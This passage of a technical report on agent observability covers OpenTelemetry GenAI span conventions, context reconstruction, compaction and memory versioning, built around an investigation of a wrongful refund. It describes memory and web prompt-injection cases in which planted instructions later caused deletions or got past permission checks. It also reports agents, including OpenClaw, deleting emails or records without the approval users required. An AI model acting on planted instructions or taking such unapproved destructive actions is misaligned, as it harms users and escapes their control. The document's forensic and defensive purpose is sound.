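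Some work also continues after the request that caused it. Dapper can trace a program that replies to its caller before its helpers finish, because each machine writes its spans to a local log instead of sending them back with the reply. But an agent can also create work that starts much later, as OpenClaw does when it sets a reminder. When the reminder comes due the next morning, no incoming request supplies an identifier, so tracing software would normally begin a new trace. A harness could instead store the original identifiers with the scheduled job, as Dapper does with postponed tasks. That is harder when OpenClaw has put the reminder in its file of chores, which the agent can edit like any other text.

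Dapper also has trouble with work done in bulk. If a program combines several requests into one disk write, Dapper attributes the whole write to only one of them. The same problem would arise if an agent refunded ten customers with a single tool call.

The largest difference between distributed tracing and agent logging concerns the payload, the data in a request and its reply. Dapper stores the name of each function that one program calls in another, but for privacy reasons it does not log the payload. Developers can add notes, yet a span averages only 426 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. That is enough to find which service was slow but, according to Sigelman and colleagues, not always why, for instance when a request was waiting behind others.

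A trace without payloads could rule out only one of the six explanations for the refund, that the finance department's script issued it. The other five depend on the text the model received. Some agent-specific span types have fields for this text, but the privacy objection to recording it still applies because support tickets contain names and addresses.

Google now requires agents working on its live services to record more than its tracing system Dapper did. They must log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence (Papapanagiotou et al.).

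## What do the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI record?

Google can impose such a rule on its own agents because it controls their software. The furniture shop, its harness supplier and the payment company would first have to agree on what to record and what to call it. OpenTelemetry, the open-source tracing project, is working on such an agreement for AI systems in general.

The project publishes libraries that create spans and a protocol that carries them to whichever database stores them. Its semantic conventions define the names and meanings of the fields in a span. For example, the number of tokens in a model's input belongs in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and the count should include tokens that the provider served from its cache. If one harness left out cached tokens, its runs would look shorter than another's even when they weren't.

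*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call is, which is the problem the conventions address. The conventions do not cover storage, so the operator decides how long to keep the data and who may read it. They also do not produce the data, which comes from instrumentation, the code that creates spans while a program runs. If nobody has instrumented an operation, the trace has no span for it.

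### The span types

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level. Instrumentation must fill in required fields, and must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition is met, such as the value being available. It should fill in recommended fields by default, and it leaves opt-in fields empty unless the user turns them on. The levels below come from the version OpenTelemetry published before it moved these conventions elsewhere in mid-2026.

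A model inference span covers one call to a model. Only the kind of operation (usually `chat`) and the provider's name are required. The name of the requested model is conditionally required, as is the random seed if the request included one. The temperature, the token counts, the reason the model stopped and the name of the model that replied are recommended. The model that replied can differ from the one the harness requested. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the database company Greptime, gives the example of a request for `gpt-4o` answered by `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. An investigator could use the name of the replying model to check whether the provider had switched versions shortly before a failure. The provider's name is less reliable because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. OpenTelemetry asks only that the provider be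 named as accurately as the instrumentation can identify it, and warns that the actual provider may differ.

An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's work on a request and normally contains the spans for its model calls and tool calls. It records the agent's name, ID and version, and the conversation's ID, when these are available. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* distinguishes an agent that runs inside the company's own program from one on a remote service. The company's instrumentation cannot create spans for a remote agent's steps because they happen on another company's servers. A separate `invoke_workflow` span covers work that follows a path set in advance.

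An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. The conventions recommend recording the tool's name, along with its description and the call's identifier if available. The arguments and the result are opt-in. Many harnesses run tools directly in their own code, where automatic instrumentation may miss the calls, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to create those spans by hand.

A `retrieval` span records a search of a document collection. The search text and the list of documents found are both opt-in, and each listed document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. Even with the list turned on, the shop might learn that the agent found the order summary but not which price the summary contained.

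### The refund as a span tree

Suppose the shop's harness puts the ticket and the order summary into the context at the start, so that the run needs only two model calls and one tool call. Instrumentation that follows version 1.41 of the conventions and leaves every opt-in field off would produce roughly this tree:

```
invoke_agent refund-agent
│     gen_ai.agent.name = refund-agent
│     gen_ai.conversation.id = ticket-5127
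│
├── chat model-a
│     gen_ai.provider.name = provider-a
│     gen_ai.request.model = model-a
│     gen_ai.response.model = model-a-2026-08-01
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 3120
│     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 41
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool refund
│     gen_ai.tool.name = refund
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_7
│     gen_ai.tool.description = Refund an amount in euros
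│
└── chat model-a
      gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 3190
      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 58
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The tree above leaves out each span's times and trace identifiers. It shows that the model's first response contained a tool call, that the harness ran the refund tool once and that the second response ended the run. The 900-euro amount doesn't appear because it is an argument of the tool call, so the investigator has to get it from the payment company.

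The identifiers can rule out the finance department's script, as they can in any trace that reaches the payment company. The tree may also settle the question of units, because the tool's description is a recommended field and the description above mentions euros. A description without the unit would not help. The tool's full definition would normally give the unit of each argument, but that field is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default because it can be large.

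For the other four explanations, the investigator has only the token counts. If similar tickets usually produce inputs of about 3,100 tokens and this one had produced 4,500, the input would have contained something extra, which might have been an old memory note, a hidden instruction or a long complaint from the customer. A short injected line would barely change the count.

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. According to Greptime, the agent and the tool server used to produce separate traces, with nothing to join them. Under the MCP conventions, each side creates a span named after the request, such as `tools/call refund`, and the server's span goes beneath the client's. The client's span can also include the MCP session, protocol version and request number. If a tool span already exists for the call, the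 MCP instrumentation adds its fields to that span, so the trace does not show the call twice.

The two sides join up only if both use W3C's trace identifiers, which the payment company may not do.

### Where the text of the messages goes

Three opt-in fields hold the text of a model call. `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds standing instructions that the harness sends separately from the conversation, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the conversation so far, in the order the harness sent it, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the reply. Together with the tool definitions, these fields would record most of the information available to the model, and an investigator could use them to test all of the explanations that the default tree leaves open.

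OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and replies out by default because the text is often large and sensitive. It cites storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. An early version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, was looser. It allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and replies if it also provided a way to turn this off.

A company that wants the text has a choice of three places for it.

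- **On the span.** This is the simplest arrangement, and OpenTelemetry considers it best for testing or for storage that complies with privacy rules. Anyone who can read the trace can then read the customer's ticket, and a long conversation may exceed the database's limit for one field.
- **In an event.** An event is a separate record with its own time, and this one has the name `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`. A company can send events to a different database from its traces and keep them for a different period. Wang notes that not every programming language has support for them yet.
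- **In outside storage.** The span then holds only a reference to a file elsewhere, which can have its own access rules. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data.

Instrumentation can support outside storage by letting a company supply a hook, a function that receives the full text and the span after each model call. OpenTelemetry has released a Python hook that can upload to several types of storage.

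The instrumentation should call the hook even when the sampler discards the span. The text of the 900-euro refund could therefore survive in a system that keeps only one trace in a thousand. But the reference to the file would be lost with the span, so the investigator would need another way to find the file, such as a ticket number in its name. The text published before the move also lacks a common format for these references and contains only a note that one still has to be written.

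The stored text may also differ from what the model received. The hook can alter messages, for instance to remove names and addresses, and any copy on the span should then contain the altered version. Instrumentation can also let users filter or shorten messages. A rule that cut each message after 2,000 characters would remove a hidden instruction at the end of a long ticket, and the investigator would see a harmless complaint. Investigators therefore need to know which filters were in force at the time of the failure.

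### Versions and current status

The working group behind these conventions started in April 2024, and Greptime says the group's original task was only to trace calls to models. Before version 1.37, instrumentation created a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. Version 1.37 replaced these events with the three text fields, so an investigator can find the whole input of one call in one place. Each later version up to 1.41 added something for AI systems.

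| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Message history in three fields; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls; an event for the results of quality checks |
| 1.39 | Spans for MCP |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflow spans; counts of reasoning tokens; separate spans for local and remote agents; the tool's name required in the name of its span |

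The shop could have used the event for quality checks to record the result of a program that compared each refund with the price of the returned goods. The event can attach that result to the model call as a score with an explanation. The shop would have had to supply the program, because OpenTelemetry defines only the format of the result.

OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the AI conventions in May 2026. According to Wang, the move came with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions in June and lets the AI conventions change on their own schedule. The old address now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that points to the new one. The main project marks its old AI definitions as deprecated only because they have moved.

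The conventions still have the status "Development", so names and structures can change. Wang found that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. In May, Greptime knew of no public timetable for a stable version, but it considered the main ideas settled and thought it reasonable to build on them. A company that wants to name a numbered release in a contract therefore has to use the 1.41 series.

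A company's traces may also follow an older version of the conventions. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old output by default. Users get the newer fields by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. If a company installed such instrumentation and never changed the setting, its traces would have `gen_ai.system` where current documentation has `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for the newer name would find nothing. If the company changed the setting partway through the period under investigation, a search would need both names.

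That setting does not turn on recording of message text. Many instrumentations have a second setting for this, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, which an engineer could easily overlook after finding the first.

### Approvals, memory, credentials and side effects

The twelve kinds of record that a full investigation of the refund would draw on compare with the conventions as follows.

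| Record | What the conventions offer | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions and messages for each model call | No |
| Retrieved documents | Identifiers and scores; the text is not mandatory | No |
| Tool definitions | The full list | No, apart from the description of a tool that the agent used |
| Tool inputs and outputs | Arguments and result of each call | No |
| Memory state | Separate reads and writes, since 2026 | Only if the developer instruments them |
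| Recorded reasoning | A count of reasoning tokens; any text would be in the output messages | The text is not |
| Model and settings | Model version, temperature, seed | Yes, where available |
| Approvals | No field | – |
| Identity | The agent and the conversation, but not the person behind the request | Yes, where available |
| Credential | No field | – |
| Side effect | No field | – |
| Time | Start and end of every span | Yes |

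The memory row is the newest, and the text from before the move has no memory operations. In February 2026 a developer, nagkumar91 (2026), drafted code for tracing the memory software Mem0, with fields such as `gen_ai.memory.namespace` and `gen_ai.memory.content`. By August, Wang listed memory operations among those in the new repository, and the field names had changed. *Memory*, documentation from the monitoring company Latitude, which accepts these spans, lists seven operations: creating, updating, deleting and searching records, a combined "create or update", and creating or deleting a whole store. The content of a note goes in `gen_ai.memory.records`. If the developer leaves that field out, Latitude can show that a note changed but not what it contained.

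In Latitude's examples, the developer manually adds a memory span around each call to the memory software. An agent that keeps its notes in a text file, as OpenClaw does with its chores, would normally edit them with a general file tool. The trace would then contain a tool call without its arguments, and nothing in it would indicate that the agent had changed its own memory. A harness that copies notes into the context at the start of a session might produce no memory span.

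The conventions have no dedicated span or field for approvals. If the harness paused until a supervisor agreed to the refund, the tree would show a gap of some minutes between the model's request and the tool call, and a slow computer would leave the same gap. Harnesses can record approvals in their own formats. Wang mentions that TrueForge, a harness made by Wang's company TrueFoundry, issues an event for each approval, but doesn't claim that it follows the OpenTelemetry conventions.

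The span definitions don't identify the key the agent used, what the key permitted or who gave the agent its task. `gen_ai.agent.id` identifies the agent, and `server.address` can show where the model request went. The tree would look the same if the shop's agent had issued the refund on the orders of someone who had no right to ask for it.

The field that comes closest to recording a side effect is the tool's result, but it holds the payment company's reply, not the change in its books. OpenTelemetry provides for a result only if the call succeeded. If the payment company made the refund but its reply got lost, the span would record a `timeout` error and no result. If the harness then tried again, the customer would be refunded twice and receive 1,800 euros in total, but the trace would show one failure and one success.

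*Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, April 2026) argued that planning should have its own span because it has its own duration, errors and place in the tree. The proposal added no new fields, so the span would show, for example, that the agent spent four seconds on a plan and whether an error occurred. The plan itself would have to come from the opt-in text. Wang lists planning among the operations in the new repository.

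The shop can add its own fields, such as the supervisor's name and the refund limit. Wang recommends keeping these alongside the standard fields so that general tools still work. An outside auditor would then need the shop to explain what each added field means, which shared conventions are supposed to make unnecessary.

### Other formats

OpenInference, a set of conventions maintained by Arize AI, also uses OpenTelemetry's spans, but its instrumentation records inputs and outputs unless the developer hides them. Its field for a retrieved document includes the document's text. With those defaults, the shop would probably have recorded the ticket, the order summary and the figure of 900, but also its customers' names and addresses, in a database that its engineers can read.

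Trajectory formats don't use spans. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, from the agent-testing framework Harbor, stores a run in one file as a numbered list of steps, with the messages, the tool calls, their results and, optionally, the model's reasoning. This suits reading a run from beginning to end or comparing two agents. The file contains only what passed through the harness, so it has no equivalent of the payment company's span.

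PROV-AGENT builds on PROV, a W3C standard for describing where data came from. PROV covers entities (such as documents), activities, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. It can record that an activity used or generated an entity, and that one agent acted on behalf of another. PROV-AGENT adds model calls, prompts, responses and tools. In the shop's case, a record could show that a model call used the ticket and the order summary and generated the request for 900 euros. The "on behalf of" relation could also be used to record the delegation that OpenTelemetry's AI spans leave out. The record would still not show which of the two documents led the model to the wrong amount.

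Project 24970 of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, on AI system logging, approaches the subject from the side of governance. It covers the capabilities a logging system needs and the information a logged event should contain, for AI systems of all kinds. It is more general than a list of field names, so a company could use it to decide which events to log and still need something like OpenTelemetry's conventions to record them.

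## How can an investigator recover what the model saw?

The furniture shop's support software lets employees read any refund conversation in full, but the model never received the conversation in that form. Before each model call, the harness builds a new context from the conversation and other sources.

This step is called context assembly, and it can be written as a function. At step *t* of a run, the context is

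*Cₜ* = *A*(*Pₜ*, *Dₜ*, *Hₜ*, *Rₜ*, *Mₜ*, *Sₜ*)

where *P* is the system prompt (the standing instructions), *D* the tool definitions, *H* the history of messages, tool calls and results, *R* the text retrieved from documents, *M* the notes loaded from memory, and *S* the settings, such as the length at which the harness shortens the history. *A* is the harness's assembly code. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the context as the output of an assembly function, which formats the pieces and joins them together.

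A saved conversation contains *H* and little else. The outdated unit that could explain the 900-euro refund would be in *D*, and the old note about the botched delivery in *M*. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured the effect of one such input, a note in memory. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. When the memory contained a note that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. An investigator with only the question and the search results could not explain the difference.

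### Cleared tool results and deleted turns

Even *H* can differ from the history that the model received. Anthropic offers a setting that removes old tool results once the input passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the server replaces the oldest results with a placeholder and keeps the three most recent calls with their results. If an order summary is removed, the model still receives the call that looked it up, but not what the summary contained.

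Anthropic's server clears tool results after the harness has sent its request, so the shop's copies of the history and the request still contain text that the model did not receive. The server's response gives only the number of tool results cleared and the number of tokens removed. With this response, an investigator can usually work out which results were missing, because the server clears the oldest first and skips results from any tools the shop has exempted. If the shop saved only the text of the reply, its files won't show that anything was missing.

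Harnesses can also clear tool results themselves. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a method in the coding agent OpenCode that keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results, and replaces older results with a placeholder. A copy of the request saved as it leaves the harness would contain the same placeholder the model saw.

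Whole turns can disappear too, for instance when a user returns to an earlier point and restarts from there. A transcript that keeps the abandoned turns makes it look as if the model still had them. Conversely, turns removed from the request can still affect the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of seven families of open-weight models in which the harness had removed an abandoned branch from the request, but the server still held its intermediate calculations for that text. These calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the server's cache fixed every one. Shah and Kathrotia expect this fault mainly where a server keeps such state between requests. When it occurs, even an exact copy of the request would mislead an investigator.

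### Summaries in place of the history

Compaction by summary replaces more of the history at once. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature in which Claude writes the summary on the server. In the older of the feature's two versions, described in AWS's *Compaction*, the server summarizes the history at 150,000 tokens by default and returns the summary as readable text. In later requests it ignores everything before the summary, so the shop can send the whole history while the model receives only the summary and what came after it. In the newer version, the harness requests the summary and replaces the old messages with it. The server signs the summary and rejects it if anyone has altered it. A shop that stores the responses has the summary in both versions.

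OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers, but returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. The shop can store this item and send it back, but can't tell from it whether a particular instruction survived. A harness that writes its own summaries avoids this problem.

Instructions often don't survive compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until she said so. It deleted a large part of her inbox, and she stopped it by killing the processes on her computer, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her as explaining that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". To check that explanation, an investigator would need the summary that compaction produced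 and the requests that followed it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction until its context reached 100,000 tokens, when the harness compacted the context and told the agent to continue. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction. Losing the instruction therefore made deletion much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of the sessions that lost it.

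The experiment used a single open-weight model. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code, in which users had given 269 instructions before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost 6.2% of those about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A language model judged which instructions had been kept, and a second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. So the prohibitions that matter most to someone investigating a deletion are among the instructions a summary is most likely to omit.

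### Text that the harness doesn't hold

A harness can also leave the conversation history with the provider. OpenAI lets it send only the user's new message and the identifier of the previous response, and adds the earlier conversation from its own storage. A captured request then lacks the earlier conversation, and recovering it depends on OpenAI still having it.

Other software may change a request before it reaches the model. Some companies send their model calls through a proxy, a program between the harness and the provider. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes one that can call a separate model to summarise the history and insert the summary into the system prompt. A company that records requests before they reach such a proxy will miss these changes. Recording requests as they leave the proxy would capture them, but not anything the provider adds, such as the system message that OpenAI's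 server puts before a Codex conversation.

A request may contain only the address of an image or the identifier of an uploaded file. If the image or file is gone, the request doesn't show what the model received. Agents that operate a computer through its screen depend on screenshots, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that nobody can take a screenshot again once the screen has changed. The harness therefore has to store screenshots, whereas it can usually rerun a command whose output it has dropped, although the output may have changed. Some of these agents also compress older images or replace them with text descriptions, so an investigator needs to know which version the model received at each step.

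### Retrieved documents

Documents change after an agent has read them. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics* describes a hypothetical customer who disputes a refund six days after an agent issued it. By then the company has edited the prompt four times, switched models and rebuilt the index, the searchable copy of its documents that the agent retrieves passages from. The log shows which agent issued the refund, but nobody can tell what the agent had read.

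An employee may also have corrected the shop's order summary since the refund, so the document's number alone is not enough to recover what the model saw.

| What the log keeps | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Address or document number | Which document the agent opened | What it contained at the time |
| The text of the passage | Which price the model received | What else the search could have found |
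| A hash of the text | Whether a surviving copy matches what the agent read | The text itself, if no copy survives |
| A dated version of the index | What the document contained, and what else the search could have found | Anything outside the index, such as a web page |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text changes the code. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that stores hashes of the sources an agent used. In the shop's case, a hash would prove that the order summary had changed. It would not give the old price, but an investigator who suspected 900 could put that figure back, recalculate the hash and check for a match. This works only if the rest of the text is unchanged.

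*ContextNest* (2026) is a system for managing the documents that agents read. Each time an agent opens a document, the system logs the document's address, version number and author, the time, and a checkpoint that identifies the state of the whole collection. An investigator can go back to that state and rerun the search, as long as the old versions still exist. The version restores the whole document, so the investigator also needs to know which passage the search returned. When the agent fetches live data through a tool, ContextNest logs a hash of the result, so the text may be lost.

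The text is the most useful record for the refund, but a dated index is better for finding out why an agent missed a document. The shop can keep both, and it can avoid storing a text twice by filing it under its hash and logging only the hash.

### Three ways to record the context

**Request capture** stores *C* itself, the exact input at every step. TRACE, Hagar's software for running experiments on agents, saves both the complete context before each model call and the request as the harness sends it. The investigator doesn't have to rebuild anything, but the shop stores the early messages again at every step. The copy can also differ from what the model saw if the input changes after the software copies it, as when Anthropic's server clears part of it.

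**Incremental logging** stores only what each step adds, such as a new message, a tool call or its result. This takes much less space than saving the full context each time. It preserves the order of events, but it preserves the context the model saw only if the harness never shortens, reorders or inserts anything.

**Incremental logging with versioned assembly code** stores the additions, the other inputs and the version of *A*, so that an investigator can calculate *C* afterwards. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built an agent system at Amazon that works this way. Its log begins with the system prompt, and the harness only adds to it. For example, going back to an earlier turn adds a record that cancels the later turns. The code that prepares the model's view uses only the log, so the same records always produce the same view.

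L3M's log omits only one part of each request, a few notes chosen for the model that will receive it. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a request exactly also requires those notes and the version of the code that formats the request. A less carefully built harness could easily have several such gaps without its developers knowing.

An investigator who rebuilds a request to the model can use a hash to check it for errors. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that hashes each entire request, including the model's name and the tool definitions, and uses the hash to find the recorded response when the run is repeated. If an agent's operator saved such a hash at every step, the investigator could compare it with the hash of the rebuilt request. A different hash would show that the reconstruction was wrong, though not where. If the hashes matched, the reconstruction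 would be as good as a captured request.

### A run that loses a prohibition

Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to look for duplicate customer records and adds, "Do not delete anything until I confirm." The harness compacts the history just before the fourth model call.

| Step | What the model receives, besides the system prompt and tools | Model's response | Prohibition in the context? |
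|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request | Asks for the March records | Yes |
| 2 | The request and the March records | Asks for the April records | Yes |
| 3 | The request and both months | Asks for the May records | Yes |
| 4 | A summary: "Task: remove duplicates. 31 found from March to May. June remains." | Asks for the June records | No |
| 5 | The summary and the June records | Deletes 38 records | No |

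With request capture, the investigator can open the five requests and see that the first three contain the prohibition and the last two do not. This rules out the explanation that the model had the rule in its context and ignored it. A model call also produced the summary, and if the harness captured that call, the investigator can see that the summarising model received the prohibition and left it out.

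A plain incremental log contains the employee's message, the records for four months and the deletion. Read in order, these entries wrongly suggest that the agent ignored an explicit instruction. If the log also recorded the compaction, the investigator would at least know that the instruction might have been lost. benbrandt's *Session Compaction* proposes adding such entries to the Agent Client Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to the programs people use them through. The entries would mark when a compaction starts and finishes, but including the summary would be optional.

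The investigator can run the versioned assembly code over the log and get the same five contexts, provided the log contains the summary. If it doesn't, the code has to generate a new summary with a model, and the new one might keep the prohibition. The investigator also needs the original settings. If the shop has since raised the length at which the harness compacts the context and nobody recorded the old value, the rebuilt fourth context could contain the employee's full message, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model had seen it.

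None of the three designs would be enough if OpenAI's server had compacted the history. The requests for steps four and five would then contain the encrypted item, and the investigator could not read it to check whether it included the prohibition.

### Which model answered

The settings also include the model's name, which is often an alias that the provider can later point to a newer version. Looking up the alias a month after the deletion would show the version it points to then, which may not be the one the agent used. The harness therefore has to save the dated name that the provider returns with each response. TRACE records both the name it requested and the name the provider reported.

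Some model names don't show whether they will always refer to the same model. Of the four names Salle and colleagues list for the models they called, only `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` contains a date. The others are `claude-opus-4-6`, `gpt-5.3-codex` and `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. When a provider reports no dated version, the time of the call and the provider's release notes are the best substitute.

The model version affects what the model saw as well as how it responded. In tests where tasks came with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The harness may also use a cheaper model for summaries than for the task itself, so the log needs a dated name for each model. In L3M, a call that falls back to another model carries that model's notes, so an investigator who had the wrong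 model name would rebuild the wrong context.

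## How can an agent's memory be restored to its state at the time of the failure?

The harness loads notes from memory into the model's input, but the agent may have rewritten those notes by the time anyone investigates.

### Files, vectors, graphs and profiles

The simplest memory store is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. The system prompt gives the folder's location, and the agent reads and edits the files with the same tools it uses for any other file. One store can hold up to 2,000 files.

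A vector database stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. The harness reads from the database by converting a question into an embedding and retrieving the notes whose embeddings are closest to it. Niksarli and Baheti (2026) point out in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* that an update in a standard vector store overwrites the old embedding, so the earlier state is lost.

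A graph stores notes or facts as points joined by links, so the agent can, for example, follow links from a customer to that customer's orders. In Niksarli and Baheti's graph, each memory has a permanent point, and every change attaches a new version to it.

The provider's own processes can also write an agent's memory. Google's Memory Bank extracts memories from material a developer sends, and Google's *Agent Platform API . reasoningEngines . memories* includes a method for retrieving profiles, which are collections of facts about a user. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes. A process that never interacted with the customer may therefore have written the note that led to a failure.

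### Causes from earlier sessions

A tool result can affect only the run that receives it, unless the agent saves it in a note, which can then affect every later run that loads it. The session that produced the note may have ended weeks earlier without any error, and the failed run's trace may contain no reference to that session's trace.

An instruction planted in an agent's memory can cause damage in a later session. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) works through a case in which an agent saved an attacker's instruction as if it were a user's preference, and the agent's workspace was deleted in a later session. The paper traces the deletion back to the saved note, and from there to the session that wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites, where they got past its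 permission checks. Both are research demonstrations, so they show that such delays are possible but not how often they occur at companies. An investigator who examined only the later session would find a harmless request and an agent that followed its own notes.

### One note over nine days

Suppose an old memory note caused the furniture shop's 900-euro refund. On day 1, after the botched delivery, the agent saves the note "Refund this customer's orders in full." On day 3, it reads the note and makes the refund. On day 5, while handling another ticket, it changes the note to "Refund this customer only for returned goods." On day 9, an accountant notices the payment, and an investigator opens the memory store.

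| How the shop keeps old notes | What the investigator finds on day 9 | What it suggests about day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It overwrites them | The text from day 5 | The model ignored a correct note |
| A snapshot every week, on days 0 and 7 | No note on day 0, the text from day 5 on day 7 | The agent had no note, or ignored a correct one |
| A snapshot every night | The text from day 1, in four snapshots | The wrong note was there, but its author is unknown |
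| An append-only log of changes | Both texts, with the time and author of each | The wrong note was there, and a known session wrote it |

Weekly snapshots would have captured the first note if they had fallen on different days. If snapshots are *k* days apart and a note lasts *d* days, with *d* less than *k*, the chance that a snapshot includes it is *d*/*k*. For this note, that is 4/7, or 57%. Nightly snapshots are much more reliable but still miss a note that the agent writes and replaces in one afternoon. They also leave the order of events within a day uncertain. If the agent had written the note on day 3, that night's snapshot would not have shown whether the note came before or after the refund.

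### Logging every change

In an append-only log, the harness adds an entry for each change and never edits or removes an earlier one. To rebuild the memory at time *t*, an investigator starts with an empty store and applies the entries in order:

*M*(*t*) = apply(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₖ)

where *e*ₖ is the last entry made at or before *t*. For the moment of the refund on day 3, only the entry from day 1 qualifies, which gives the note telling the agent to refund everything. This works only if the log starts when the store does and deletions have entries too. Otherwise a note that the agent had deleted before the refund would reappear in the rebuilt memory.

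Applying years of entries can be slow, so a system can also store snapshots and start from the last one before *t*. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to Google's open-source kit for building agents. The software logs every write and saves a snapshot of the whole memory each time, so any past state can be retrieved with one lookup, but this takes more storage.

An entry for the note from day 1 could look like this:

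```
time       day 1, 10:47:12
operation  created
file       /customers/5127.md
content    Refund this customer's orders in full.
writer     session 318
source     delivery complaint, message 2
```

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* describes a similar record. Every change to a file creates a version that records the time, the type of change (created, modified or deleted), the text, a hash of the text and the identity of the writer. The writer can be an agent's session, a person, a service account or an API key. When an agent makes the change, the version identifies its session but not the user or key that started the session. The investigator has to look that up in the session's own record, which someone may have deleted.

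The history may not last long enough either. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, though it always keeps the most recent ones. Google also saves a new version whenever a memory changes (Google Cloud, *Memory revisions*) and keeps it for 365 days by default (Google Cloud, *REST Resource*). On day 9, both would still have the note from day 1. If the accountant had noticed the payment on day 40, Anthropic's copy might be gone unless the shop had exported it.

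Routine maintenance can destroy the history sooner. Dreaming writes its reorganised notes to a new store, and Anthropic suggests that developers then archive the old one, which makes it read-only, or delete it, which also deletes every version. Undoing a bad change can destroy history too. Su and colleagues' software deletes all versions after the one it restores, so if the shop noticed the refund on day 3 and returned the memory to day 0, it would lose the snapshot with the faulty note. Anthropic's store keeps the faulty version in the history, because a developer undoes a change by writing the old text back as a new version.

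### When a fact was true and when the agent recorded it

Suppose the shop's manager had cancelled this customer's right to full refunds on day 2, but the agent learned of it only on day 5. The refund on day 3 broke the shop's rule but matched the agent's memory. To show both, the memory store must record each fact's valid time, the period when it was true in the world, and its transaction time, the period when the store contained it.

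*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps for each entry, two for each kind of time. With them, the shop's store would contain three rows after day 5:

| Rule | True from | True until | Recorded on | Replaced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in full | Day 1 | No known end | Day 1 | Day 5 |
| Refund in full | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 5 | – |
| Refund returned goods only | Day 2 | No known end | Day 5 | – |

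A query then takes two dates and returns only the rows whose periods include both. A query for what the store contained on day 3 about day 3 returns only the first row, which explains the payment. A query for what the store contains on day 9 about day 3 returns only the third row, which shows that the payment was wrong.

Some systems merge the two times. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that dates each fact to the message that stated it, and acknowledges that this misdates changes that are reported late. The shop's new rule would appear to begin on day 5, so an investigator relying on that date would conclude that the refund on day 3 had been correct.

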